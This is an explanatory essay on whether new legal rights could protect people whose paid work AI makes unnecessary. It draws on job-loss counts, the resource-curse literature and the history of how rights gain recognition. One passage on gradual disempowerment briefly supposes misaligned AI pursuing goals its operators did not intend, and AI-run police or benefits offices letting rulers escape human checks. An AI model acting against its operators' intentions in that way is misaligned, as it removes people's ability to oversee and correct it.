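# Can new legal rights protect people whose work AI makes unnecessary?

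## What would a right have to do for people whose work is no longer needed?

Most adults live on what they or someone in their household earns. Many could lose that income if software and robots come to do most paid work for less than a person needs to live on. The companies and governments that run those machines would grow richer and more capable. One proposed safeguard is a law that sets out what they owe people who can no longer earn and gives someone the power to enforce it. Countries already have experience with related laws, including rights to housing and health care, rights against decisions by software and, more recently, rights over brain data. Most of that experience comes from societies that still needed most people's work, so it is unclear how much of it would apply.

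People are economically redundant when their labour no longer earns a living wage because machines do the work more cheaply. The term describes the market for their labour, not their worth or skill. A translator can be as good as she ever was and still be redundant if software produces a passable translation for a few pence.

Kuttner (2026), in *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?*, retells a parable by the economist Wassily Leontief in which production becomes so automated that only one worker remains, and her job is to flip the switch. Leontief asked who would get the wealth, and what everyone else would do for a living. Kuttner thinks the first question is already answered (a very small number of very rich people) and that Leontief understated the second problem, because he had factories in mind and much service work is now at risk too.

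The parable leaves open a legal question, which is whether all those other people can still vote or sue. What a right would have to do for them depends on the answer, and there are three situations to distinguish.

Partial displacement means that some workers lose their jobs to machines in a democracy that otherwise works. Most people still have jobs and pay tax, and officials mostly obey court rulings. In this case, a right only has to support a person until she finds another job or retires, and get her a fair hearing if an official refuses that support.

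A more extreme scenario is replacement with working institutions, in which machines do most of the labour but elections still change governments and courts still bind them. National income goes mainly to the owners of the machines, so a state that relies on taxing wages has to find other revenue. Unemployment insurance, which people earn by paying in while they work, makes little sense for a thirty-year-old who has never had a job. A right would have to provide a permanent income to a large part of the population, and voters would have to keep it in force for decades.

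If AI replaces workers and power is also concentrated, a few actors own or command the machines, including those that do the work of the police, the army and the offices that pay benefits. Courts may still issue judgments, but the people who would enforce them are gone or answer to the party that lost. A right would have to restrain these actors even though they could ignore it with little consequence.

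### Jobs and forecasts in late 2026

The United States, which has the most detailed public counts, is at most in the early stages of partial displacement. Unemployment fell to 4 per cent in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). According to a Goldman Sachs tracker, 25 per cent of American workplaces use AI and another 28.2 per cent expect to within six months (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026).

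Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, publishes a widely quoted count of jobs lost to AI. Its staff collect employers' announcements of job cuts and sort them by the reason given. The firm's *Challenger Report* for November (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 announced cuts for the month and 692,510 for the year so far, 41 per cent below the same months of 2025. Employers named AI as the reason for 20,992 of the November cuts and for 142,393 since January, about a fifth of the year's total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the firm's figures. These numbers are consistent with the firm's *Challenger Report* for July (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026), which attributed 112,713 cuts to AI for the year and 184,538 since tracking began in 2023. By November, both totals had risen by exactly 29,680, to 142,393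 and 214,218.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear what the count measures. Lichtenberg reports that the firm counted a record 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May and 1,265 in October. Total announced cuts roughly halved between those two months, while AI-attributed cuts fell to a thirtieth. Companies changed whom they cut or how they explained it, since AI did not become that much less useful over the summer. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says that naming AI in an announcement can please investors and put off employees, so companies have reasons both to overstate AI's role and to keep quiet about it.

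Goldman's economists made a similar count and got 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026. That count leaves out vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. The economists also modelled the net loss in affected industries, which was about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, with the drag showing in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. They estimate that data-centre building has lifted construction employment 319,000 above its trend, though those jobs end when construction finishes. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, says she sees no mass replacement in the labour data. Her point would hold even if the counts were far too high or far too low.

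Forecasters disagree about how long this will last. At the early end, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. At the late end, the median expert in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, gave 2050 as the year when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. Both forecasts are about AI's capabilities. Redundancy also depends on what AI costs and how fast employers reorganise around it, so it could come years after either date.

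### What a legal right is

A legal right is a claim that one party holds and another party has a duty to honour. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld described this relationship in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), partly because lawyers also used the word "right" for other things. A person who is free to apply for a benefit has a liberty, which means she does no wrong by applying, but nobody has to pay her just because she is free to apply. She has a claim only if a particular body, called the duty-bearer, must pay her when she qualifies. The claim becomes a codified right when legislators or treaty-makers write it into a constitution, a statute or a treaty.

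Some rights, such as freedom of speech and protection from arbitrary arrest, are rights to be left alone, and the early written constitutions contained little else. Others are rights to be provided with schooling, medical care, housing or an income, which lawyers call social and economic rights. International IDEA's *Social and Economic Rights* (2014), a guide for people drafting constitutions from an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, presents the argument that the two kinds differ only in degree. On this view, even a right against the state, such as the right to a fair trial, requires someone to pay for courts, and a right to housing includes a ban on arbitrary eviction as well as spending.

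A right to be left alone does not feed someone without a wage. A right to be provided for could, but it is easier to violate. A government usually has to do something to violate a right to be left alone, such as arrest a speaker, whereas it can violate a right to be provided for just by not sending the payment.

Another problem is that many existing social and economic rights belong to people as workers. Limits on hours, minimum wages, union membership and protection against unfair dismissal all depend on having an employer. In 1944, President Franklin Roosevelt listed the economic rights he wanted for Americans, and the first was the right to a useful and paid job. A minimum wage does not help a person who has been made redundant. She is left with public services open to everyone and payments to people in need.

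Where the right is written also matters. A constitutional right is usually entrenched, meaning that an ordinary majority cannot repeal it, and in many countries judges can strike down laws that conflict with it. But constitutional wording tends to be broad, and drafters can choose between a justiciable clause, which a court can apply to a claim and enforce, and a directive principle, which guides legislators but gives individuals no right to sue. International IDEA found that most of the world's democratic constitutions had one kind or the other.

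A statutory right comes from an ordinary act of parliament. It can set the sum, the deadline and the office that pays, which makes it far more useful day to day, but parliament can repeal it the following year. A treaty right binds the states that ratify the treaty. The main treaty in this field is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966, or ICESCR. Each country's own law determines whether a person can enforce a treaty right in its courts. The same claim often appears in a constitution, a statute and a treaty, with the most exact wording in the statute and vague wording in the treaty.

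### Six conditions for a right that changes conduct

A written right may still change nothing. Before it alters what a government or company does, six things have to be in place:

1. A clear holder. People can tell from ordinary facts who has the right.
2. A named duty-bearer. The law identifies the person, company or public body that must act or hold back.
3. A definite content. The holder, the duty-bearer and a judge can all recognise a breach.
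4. A remedy. The holder gets something that repairs the breach, such as money or a binding order.
5. An enforcer with the means to act. A court or regulator has the legal power, the staff and the access to information that the job takes.
6. A reason for the duty-bearer to obey the enforcer. Defiance costs more than compliance.

In a hypothetical case, Anna processes invoices for a freight company until it buys software to do her work and lets her go with three months' severance pay. A statute in her country gives residents who earn below a set level a right to income support, so she applies. The benefits agency runs applications through a contractor's program, which counts her severance as a continuing wage, and she receives a refusal with a reference number within a minute.

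Anna clearly holds the right, because she can prove her residence and low earnings. If the legislators had instead given the right to "workers displaced by AI", she would have to show why she lost her job, and her former employer would have the best evidence. A similar dispute arose at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, which eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union filed a grievance saying that AI had replaced them. Under the union's new contract, replacement by AI would oblige the hospital to meet union leaders. Hospital leaders called the description misleading. Challenger, Gray & Christmas could not establish what the software was and filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". If a right depends on why a worker was dismissed, the employer has a motive to give a different reason.

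The duty to support Anna could fall on the agency, the contractor or the freight company. If the statute contains only the words "everyone is entitled to support", each of them can send her to the next. The statute needs to name the agency and state that buying a program does not shift the duty to the seller. The agency also needs money. International IDEA describes a standard objection to social and economic rights, which is that a state without funds or competent administrators will fail to fulfil them.

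The right should specify what people will receive, such as 1,200 euros a month, starting within 21 days. If it promised only "adequate support", Anna and the agency could argue for years over what is adequate. It should also require a written explanation of any refusal, with the figures behind it. Those figures would show Anna at once that the agency had mistakenly counted her severance as wages.

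Then Anna needs a remedy that fits the harm. A ruling that the agency acted unlawfully would not give her money for rent, and an order to decide her application again might send it back through the same program, which would reject it again. An order to pay her, including for the months she missed, would help Anna, and an order to correct the program would also help the next claimant.

A tribunal enforces her right. She has a private right of action, which means she can bring the case herself instead of depending on a regulator's priorities. The tribunal must also be able to demand the contractor's records and hear her case before her savings run out. If it can handle 500 cases a month and the program makes the same mistake with 10,000 people, most of them won't get a hearing despite having the right.

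Even if all of this works and the tribunal orders the agency to pay, the agency still has to obey. The tribunal has no police of its own. The agency pays because an official who defied the order could lose her job or be punished for contempt, and the minister above her would have to explain the defiance to the press and to voters. Agencies in a working democracy obey so routinely that this condition is easy to overlook. Under concentrated power, the minister may have no election to lose and may not need the official. Anna could then go unpaid even if her statute fully met the first four conditions and the tribunal were fully staffed.

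A good drafter can write the first four conditions into the text. The fifth requires a budget that someone has to vote for every year. The sixth depends on what the duty-bearer stands to lose, which a drafter has very little control over.

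## Why might people who are not needed as workers be treated worse?

Governments and companies do many things for ordinary people that no court has ordered, such as building schools and paying salaries well above subsistence. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, that governments and companies do this mainly because they benefit from it, and that they will stop benefiting once machines do the work.

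On this account, a powerful organisation has two reasons to care about an ordinary person. She brings in money, as a taxpayer or an employee, and she can affect whether its leaders stay in power, by voting or by threatening to revolt. A government that relies on taxing work collects more when its citizens are educated and free to start businesses, so schools, roads, fair courts and unemployment insurance are partly investments. Similarly, Silicon Valley technology companies have offered free meals and laundry because engineers were scarce and could leave for a competitor. People who earn more can also demand more, which gives governments and employers a reason to invest in them again.

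AI breaks this loop by taking away people's earnings. A company gains nothing from training someone if software does the job for less, and a government gains no revenue from educating them. Drago and Laine think the government would lose its financial reason to fund schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers. Companies would still need customers for a while, but once most customers had lost their wages, production could shift to what companies, governments and very rich people buy, such as energy, data centres and robots. A government that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income might also fall behind a rival that didn't.

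Drago and Laine also suggest checking whether this is happening by looking at where states get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets 75 per cent. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue as these two rely on oil, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

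The economic half of the argument is fairly strong if AI does become cheaper than people at nearly everything. But it removes only one of a government's two reasons to treat people well. A government that gets nothing from its people's work may still fear their votes, so Drago and Laine also need to show that people's political power fades along with their economic usefulness. In effect, they predict that if AI replaces workers while institutions still work, power will tend to become concentrated anyway.

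### Neglect that nobody plans

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone acts on the incentive. They describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements rather than a sudden takeover. People steer these systems partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by taking part in them. A benefits office run by human clerks depends on their willingness to work there, and some will object to cruel instructions or leak them. Replacing the clerks with AI saves money but removes that check. Companies that grow richer from AI can also use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion in ways that make them even richer.

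A finance ministry might use software to rank spending by the revenue it will bring in. If adult education ranked low, the ministry might trim its budget by 3 per cent a year. Each cut would be small and each minister could defend it, but after twenty years nearly half the budget would be gone. It would be hard to say which decision a court should strike down.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether everyone would lose influence. It argues that the leaders of states and top AI companies would stay in control unless the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its operators did not intend. The danger would then be that those leaders hold too much power. This disagreement affects whom the law would have to restrain, but a redundant worker has lost her leverage either way.

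*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual human disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a big assumption, because mass unemployment could bring strikes, a collapse in consumer demand or a political ban on some uses of AI while people still had the power to insist on one. Any new right would be much easier to win in that period than after it.

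### What oil money did to governments

Nobody has observed a country that has no use for its people's work. The closest example is a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. A small workforce can produce most of the wealth there, and the government can collect it without asking much of anyone else.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil makes states less democratic. He used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, or 2,183 country-years, with democracy scored from 0 to 10 and oil measured by fuel exports as a share of GDP. Higher fuel exports predicted a lower democracy score five years later, after allowing for a country's income, Muslim population, OECD membership and earlier score, and for the year. Fuel exports worth 45 per cent of GDP, about the level in Kuwait or Nigeria, were associated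 with a score roughly one and a half points lower.

Ross considered several explanations. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly, which may weaken demands for a say in how the money is spent. They can also buy support, keep independent groups from forming and pay for larger security forces. Finally, growth from oil may not produce the educated, specialised workforce that has bargaining power against elites. This last explanation is closest to the intelligence curse, because it depends on what people can withhold.

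He reported in a footnote that the oil effect was no longer statistically significant in a fixed-effects test, which in essence compares each country with itself over time. This weakens his result because countries differ in lasting ways that are hard to measure. Weak institutions, for example, might keep a country's other industries from developing, leaving it reliant on oil, and might also make it autocratic.

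Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data from 1800 to 2006, they followed countries before and after they became resource producers and controlled for fixed differences between countries. They found no systematic resource curse. They judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had benefited politically or been unaffected, and that the other eight might have suffered.

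Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's link to democracy depended on the period. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per head in a year, so much of the long record was no use for testing oil's effect. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of producers, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 worth per head. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had checked whether the 53 states became more democratic but had not compared them with countries that lacked oil, which had moved further towards democracy.

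They argue that oil began to protect autocrats in the 1970s because governments then gained more of the profits, by nationalising the industry or forcing better terms. Until then, foreign oil companies had kept most of the money.

The later evidence mostly favours Ross's side. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a statistical synthesis of 29 studies that found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. He is hardly a neutral reviewer, but he also reports the studies that disagree. He reconciles many of them by separating a high level of oil income, which helps autocrats stay in power, from a short-term rise in it, which has no consistent effect. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* found that fifteen years after countries' oil output peaked, their average democracy score was about nine percentage points above its earlier trend,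 mainly because of countries that peaked after 1980. An AI industry has no reserves to exhaust, so people living under a government funded by it might wait a long time for a similar improvement.

The link between taxes and accountability is less settled. In his 2001 article, Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand an account of how rulers spent the money. But in a field experiment among 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, which Ross describes in the 2015 review, a taxation treatment led villagers to monitor public officials more, while a windfall treatment did not.

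This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Drago and Laine draw. Oil has helped existing autocracies survive, but its effect on existing democracies is mixed. Some studies find that it stabilises them, others find no effect, and a few find that it harms those that are poor or have weak institutions. The evidence about oil-rich governments also may not apply if AI companies keep most of the profits, as oil companies did before the 1970s. The state would then depend on those companies for revenue, which would give them a different kind of power over it.

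### Norway and the Gulf

Norway is the standard example of a country that avoided this problem. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who advised Norway's finance ministry and doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with competent officials, a press that watched them, and little corruption.

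Some statistical evidence supports the idea that oil does less political harm to countries that were democratic before they found it. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* for the finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found an apparent resource curse only when they left existing democratic institutions out of the analysis. Guyana, a much poorer democracy than Norway, is a recent test. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that its huge oil discoveries have not transformed its politics as the resource curse theory predicts, although its boom is still young.

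Norway is a less reassuring model for a world without jobs than it looks. Most of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults work, so they can strike and they pay taxes that the government would miss. Norway is evidence that a good democracy can handle an oil windfall, but not that it would stay good if voting were the only power its people had.

The Gulf monarchies come closer to that condition, because oil pays for so much and citizens produce so little of it. Many of their citizens have received free health care, subsidies and comfortable state jobs, although the logic of the intelligence curse implies that they should fare badly. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers of how people live without ordinary jobs, reports that in 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their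 national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. The review found that such jobs can sustain high wellbeing but leave people dependent on the state that provides them. Gulf governments have more recently introduced taxes and cut subsidies, and citizens have little formal power to refuse.

Oil money does not produce this generosity by itself. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s and later had resource income slightly above $8,000 per head a year. Each had one autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the wealth.

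Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Oman's rulers used oil money to win over the population when an insurgency tried to overthrow them in the 1960s and 1970s. Eibl and Hertog then compared states that faced such movements with similar states that did not. In oil-rich states, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the fifteen years after an organised threat to the central government began, and inequality in health care and education fell. Results for primary schooling were mixed. Separatist movements, which did not threaten rulers' hold on the capital, had no such effect, and nor did threats in countries without oil money to spend.

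Workers can be treated badly even when they are needed, as migrants in the Gulf monarchies have been. Foreigners make up most of the workforce there, building towers and cleaning houses. Under the kafala sponsorship system, a migrant's permission to stay has traditionally depended on her employer, who could withhold her wages or passport at little risk. Several governments have loosened the rules, but migrants rarely become citizens, and officials can deport those who organise.

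Gulf states treat these migrants much worse than the citizens whose comfort depends on them, so usefulness does not decide how states treat people. The Gulf economies need migrants as a group, but an employer can replace any one of them, and a government can send her home. Work gives people very little protection when they are not members of the society they work in. Citizens have a claim to belong, and a government cannot send them away as easily when they are discontented. A state can therefore look after people whose work it does not need, at least while it counts them as its own and has some reason to keep them content.

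### If rulers stop fearing revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that fear of revolt was central to the history of democracy. Their *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) examines why wealthy elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people who would predictably use it to tax them. Elites who only wanted to prevent revolution could have handed out money and kept control.

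Their answer was that money handed out in a crisis is a poor promise. Suppose that 10 rich people receive 70 of a country's 100 units of yearly income, and the other 90 people share 30. A revolt would destroy 40 units of yearly production for good and leave the 90 with the remaining 60. But the chance to revolt comes only about one year in ten, perhaps after a lost war. In such a year, the rich could offer everything they have. The poor know that the payments would stop once the danger had passed, so over a decade they would average at most 37 units a year:

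(1 × 100 + 9 × 30) ÷ 10 = 37

If the poor are patient, they will revolt to get 60 units. The vote lets them set taxes in quiet years as well. If they use it to raise their share to 65 units, they do better than by revolting, and the rich keep 35 units instead of losing everything.

If revolt becomes hopeless, the poor can no longer expect 60 units from it, so the rich have no reason to concede 65, or anything above the original 30. Most of that 30 was wages, which the poor also lose if machines replace them. A later book by Acemoglu and Robinson, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), also models elites taking back power through a coup when they would lose more from democracy than from the coup, so already having the vote does not necessarily protect people.

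Fear of revolt is only one reason governments have extended the vote. Politicians have also done it to win new supporters, and few of the governments that gave women the vote did so because they expected an armed uprising. These other reasons would remain even if the threat of revolt disappeared. Still, Eibl and Hertog's results fit the model well. In their cases the threat had to be organised, and brief riots and protests were unlikely to bring lasting welfare.

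AI could weaken organised opposition. Drago and Laine expect governments to use it to find nearly all serious threats early, and they think cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings futile. Their later essay on the social contract draws on research about older weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and economic inequality fell after it spread. An army of machines would reverse that change, because its owner would need few human soldiers and the machines could not refuse to fire.

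They also doubt that welfare won through threats would last, since a regime could return to repression. Eibl and Hertog are more hopeful. They expect welfare systems to sustain themselves once established, partly because cutting them would help the opposition rally support. But that deters only a government that still worries about the opposition.

### People whom democracies already support without their work

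Rich democracies already spend enormous sums on people who will never work again, which is evidence against the idea that governments will treat people worse once they aren't needed as workers. Social Security, which mostly pays pensions, is the largest programme in the United States federal budget. A government that saw its people only as sources of future tax would not pay for it. Some of this spending rewards past work, and workers may put in more effort if they expect a pension. Those reasons don't explain as easily why democracies pay, even if often not well enough, for the care of people with severe disabilities from birth, many of whom never earn a wage.

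Working voters have reasons to support pensioners and disabled people, because some are their relatives, and most workers expect to grow old and know that they could become disabled. Taxes on this working majority also provide most of the money for that support. If AI made most people's work unnecessary, the majority would need support, and paying for it would require a legislature willing and able to tax the owners of the machines.

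Voting is the best reason to expect that a government would be willing to support people it does not need as workers. If most adults are redundant, most voters are too, and their votes count the same whether or not they pay tax. Parties would have to compete for their votes in a way they have never had to compete for the votes of the unemployed. The mixed findings on oil revenue in democracies are also somewhat reassuring, because easy revenue has not reliably destroyed elections, though it has given incumbents an advantage. Ross reports in his review that windfall payments to towns in Brazil raised re-election rates and lowered the education levels of mayoral candidates.

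But the vote depends on institutions that AI could erode. Voters need to know what the government is doing, and someone has to carry out the result when an incumbent loses. Human officials and soldiers have sometimes refused to help a leader ignore an election, but a leader whose machines could do their work would not need their cooperation.

Voters do not always protect people who do not earn, including children, who cannot vote. The United States expanded its tax credit for families with children in 2021, and the share of children in poverty fell to 5.2 per cent on the Census Bureau's supplemental measure. Congress let the expansion lapse, although the country could afford it. Other pandemic aid also ended, and child poverty rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022.

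Altruism is common and does not depend on the recipient's economic value. In 2020, many governments closed businesses and gave up tax revenue to slow a disease that mainly killed old people. This is evidence against the idea that states care only about revenue, although old people also vote in large numbers. Social norms can be just as powerful. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people can feel better when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. Others no longer expect them to look for work. Societies could extend the same acceptance to people whose jobs no longer exist. But 67 per cent of respondents in an American poll thought that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, and Chan and colleagues expect such norms to persist if some people lose their jobs while others keep them. Rulers would also need to share the kinder norm, and they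 may feel less bound by it if they seldom meet or depend on the people it protects.

Abundance would make it easier to afford support for people who are not needed as workers. If a basic living standard for everyone costs 20 per cent of national income today, it would cost 2 per cent in an economy ten times as large, provided that prices of land and other scarce goods did not rise too far. Even a mildly generous elite might pay that. Drago and Laine accept that abundance could keep people materially well off, but answer that greed and competition between states have no natural limit. Equatorial Guinea is a stronger objection than either, because its rulers had about as much resource income per head as Oman's and did not spend the modest share of it that better clinics would have cost.

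Depending on others for income has drawbacks even when the support is generous. Chan and colleagues looked at spouses who rely on a partner's income. Many are content, especially when they chose the arrangement, but financial dependence can make it harder to leave an unhappy relationship and leaves them vulnerable if the money stops. An unhappy spouse can sometimes find a job, but people whose work AI has made unnecessary may not have that option.

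## How does a new claim become a recognised right?

Redundant workers would find it easiest to win a new right while they could still strike and governments still worried about their votes, so how long recognition takes matters a great deal. Earlier campaigns mostly took decades, and campaigners spent much of that time persuading the first few governments.

### How a norm spreads

Political scientists call a shared standard of proper behaviour a norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a norm spreads between countries in three stages. First, advocates persuade a few governments to adopt it. If enough governments agree, the norm cascades: other states adopt it quickly, even without much pressure at home, because their leaders want to look legitimate, fit in with similar states or think well of themselves. Eventually the norm becomes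 routine and people stop arguing about it, as most have about whether women should vote.

A cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took 82 years to reach that point, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1930, when twenty states had accepted it. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but some later did so without it. The ban on landmines spread much faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by that December.

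The one-third figure is a pattern in past successes, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms reach a tipping point or can predict when they will. It also matters which states adopt a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm would fail in its purpose without that state, so a country that made landmines counted for more than one that had none. A norm can still succeed when a powerful state opposes it, as the landmine treaty did after the United States refused to join. Petrova, who studied the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, argues that great-power opposition can even help a new norm gain support.

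Part of Finnemore and Sikkink's theory may not hold if AI concentrates power. They think governments care about their reputation abroad partly because it affects whether their own citizens obey them, and that ruling by force alone is almost impossible. A government with automated police might manage it. It could still sign a declaration to please other states, but it would have less reason to honour it.

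### Why campaigning organisations turn claims down

People with a grievance seldom have direct access to foreign governments. Bob (2009), in *New Human Rights Issues*, argues that they usually have to win over a gatekeeper, such as Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch, which can offer staff, press coverage and contacts with officials. In his account, a group describes its grievance as a right, a gatekeeper takes it up, states accept or reject it, and each country then has to put an accepted right into practice. Opponents can organise at every stage, often by invoking rights of their own, such as property rights.

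Gatekeepers consider more than the number of people a claim affects. Dalits, once called untouchables, number about 250 million across South Asia and its diaspora, yet the main human rights organisations neglected them for years. Bob thinks the decision often depends on whether a claim fits the organisation's mission, culture and methods. Human Rights Watch says it considers factors such as how severe the abuse is, whether it can get information and whether outsiders can influence the abusers. Staff who meet claimants may become committed to their cause, but managers make the decision and tend to think about the organisation's long-term interests.

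Claims tend to do best when they involve a government killing, torturing or discriminating against someone, and when the causal chain from culprit to victim is short. How campaigners describe the harm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink report that opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they renamed it "female genital mutilation" and presented it as violence against women.

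Bob offers his account as a framework for others to test. Gatekeepers may also matter less now than when he wrote. openDemocracy's *Human rights gated community or ecosystem* argues that northern governments and international organisations have lost some of their power to online activists and local groups. But online activists would still need governments to act. Bob's account also helps to explain why a serious grievance can go unrecognised for so long.

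### Tests for a new right

In the early 1980s, some lawyers worried that the United Nations was recognising new rights too easily. Alston (1984), in *Conjuring Up New Human Rights*, warned that this was undermining the General Assembly's authority to say what counts as a human right. He cited a draft declaration on youth that six governments had put to the Assembly, which included a right to be associated "with the efficient management of a healthy educational climate". Other proposals he listed included a right to sleep and a right to challenging, creative work. Alston wanted the UN to follow a set procedure of studying a proposed right and hearing from governments and experts before the Assembly proclaimed it.

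Two years later, the UN General Assembly adopted *Setting international standards in the field of human rights* (1986), also called resolution 41/120. It contains guidelines for new human rights agreements, which should:

- be consistent with existing human rights law;
- be fundamental and derive from the dignity and worth of the human person;
- be precise enough to create identifiable and practicable rights and obligations;
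- provide, where appropriate, realistic and effective machinery for putting them into practice, including reporting;
- attract broad international support.

The third and fourth guidelines cover much of what a drafter would have to decide for someone like Anna, the invoice clerk whose benefits agency wrongly refused to pay her, but none of the five covers why a government would obey.

Jimoh, in *The Status of “New Rights” Before the African Human Rights Commission*, treats these as conditions that a new right must meet, but the Assembly's resolution only invited governments and UN bodies to bear them in mind. Bob thinks acceptance has always been a political decision, as Alston himself predicted. Still, by Jimoh's count, the Assembly recognised only two new rights in twelve years, to water and sanitation in 2010 and to a healthy environment in 2022, while more than fifty others were waiting.

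### The right to a healthy environment

In June 1972, governments meeting in Stockholm declared that people have a fundamental right to an environment that permits a life of dignity. The declaration was not legally binding, but countries began to put the right into their own law. Portugal's constitution of 1976 was among the first to include it. More than 100 states now have it in their constitutions or legislation, according to an International Court of Justice figure that Foster cites in *A Human Right to a Clean, Healthy and Sustainable Environment*.

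The UN's Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states, recognised the right in October 2021, 49 years after Stockholm. According to OpenGlobalRights' *The end of the beginning*, China, India, Japan and Russia abstained, and diplomats in New York knew little about the subject because most of the discussion had taken place in Geneva. Costa Rica, the Maldives, Morocco, Slovenia and Switzerland led the effort to win them over, with help from UN officials and a research group that ran seminars.

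Nine months later, on 28 July 2022, the UN General Assembly adopted *The human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment* by 161 votes to none, with eight abstentions. India and Japan voted in favour this time, as did the United States, which had not supported a new right at the UN for over fifty years.

A yes vote committed these governments to very little. Norway, Poland and New Zealand voted for the resolution and then described it as a political declaration. India said that only a treaty could create a new human right, and Britain took a similar position. OpenGlobalRights argues that states would never negotiate a treaty without first recognising the right politically. It adds that nearly every right in today's human rights treaties began in the Universal Declaration of 1948, which was also a political document. That is a good reason to start with a declaration, but it took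 18 years to write the Universal Declaration's rights into the two main treaties, and another ten for those treaties to come into force.

In March 2019, students from the Pacific islands started a campaign for the International Court of Justice to give an opinion on climate change, as Eye on ESG's *ICJ issues opinion on state obligations in respect of climate change* (2025) recounts. The court delivered it on 23 July 2025, more than six years after the campaign began and three years after the Assembly's vote. The opinion is advisory, so it does not bind states, though other courts are likely to take it seriously.

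Lawyers disagree about what the court decided. Verfassungsblog's *A Right Foundational to Humanity's Existence* (2025) reports that the judges unanimously held that the right is a binding norm of international law. Foster's more cautious reading is safer. The court called the right "inherent in the enjoyment of other human rights", but left it out of its formal conclusions and did not explicitly find it to be customary law, which binds states because they consistently act as though it does. Judge Aurescu, who believes the right is customary law, confirmed that the court had not said so.

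Even on that reading, the earlier steps were useful. In 2025 the court supported its reasoning with national laws, regional treaties and the Assembly's vote for the 2022 resolution, which some governments had called merely political at the time. The process took 53 years, from the Stockholm declaration to the opinion.

### Do new rights weaken old ones?

Critics call the spread of new rights "human rights inflation" because they think each addition devalues the others, as printing money devalues a currency. Marks (2016) quotes one who complains of a "surplus of human rights" that has left them without value. Jimoh cites a more careful version from the legal scholar Eric Posner, who argues that as rights multiply, they come to protect so many interests that a government can no longer use them to decide which to put first. A government criticised for jailing journalists could then reply that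 it was fulfilling the right to health. Some philosophers would therefore keep the list to a few dozen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights*.

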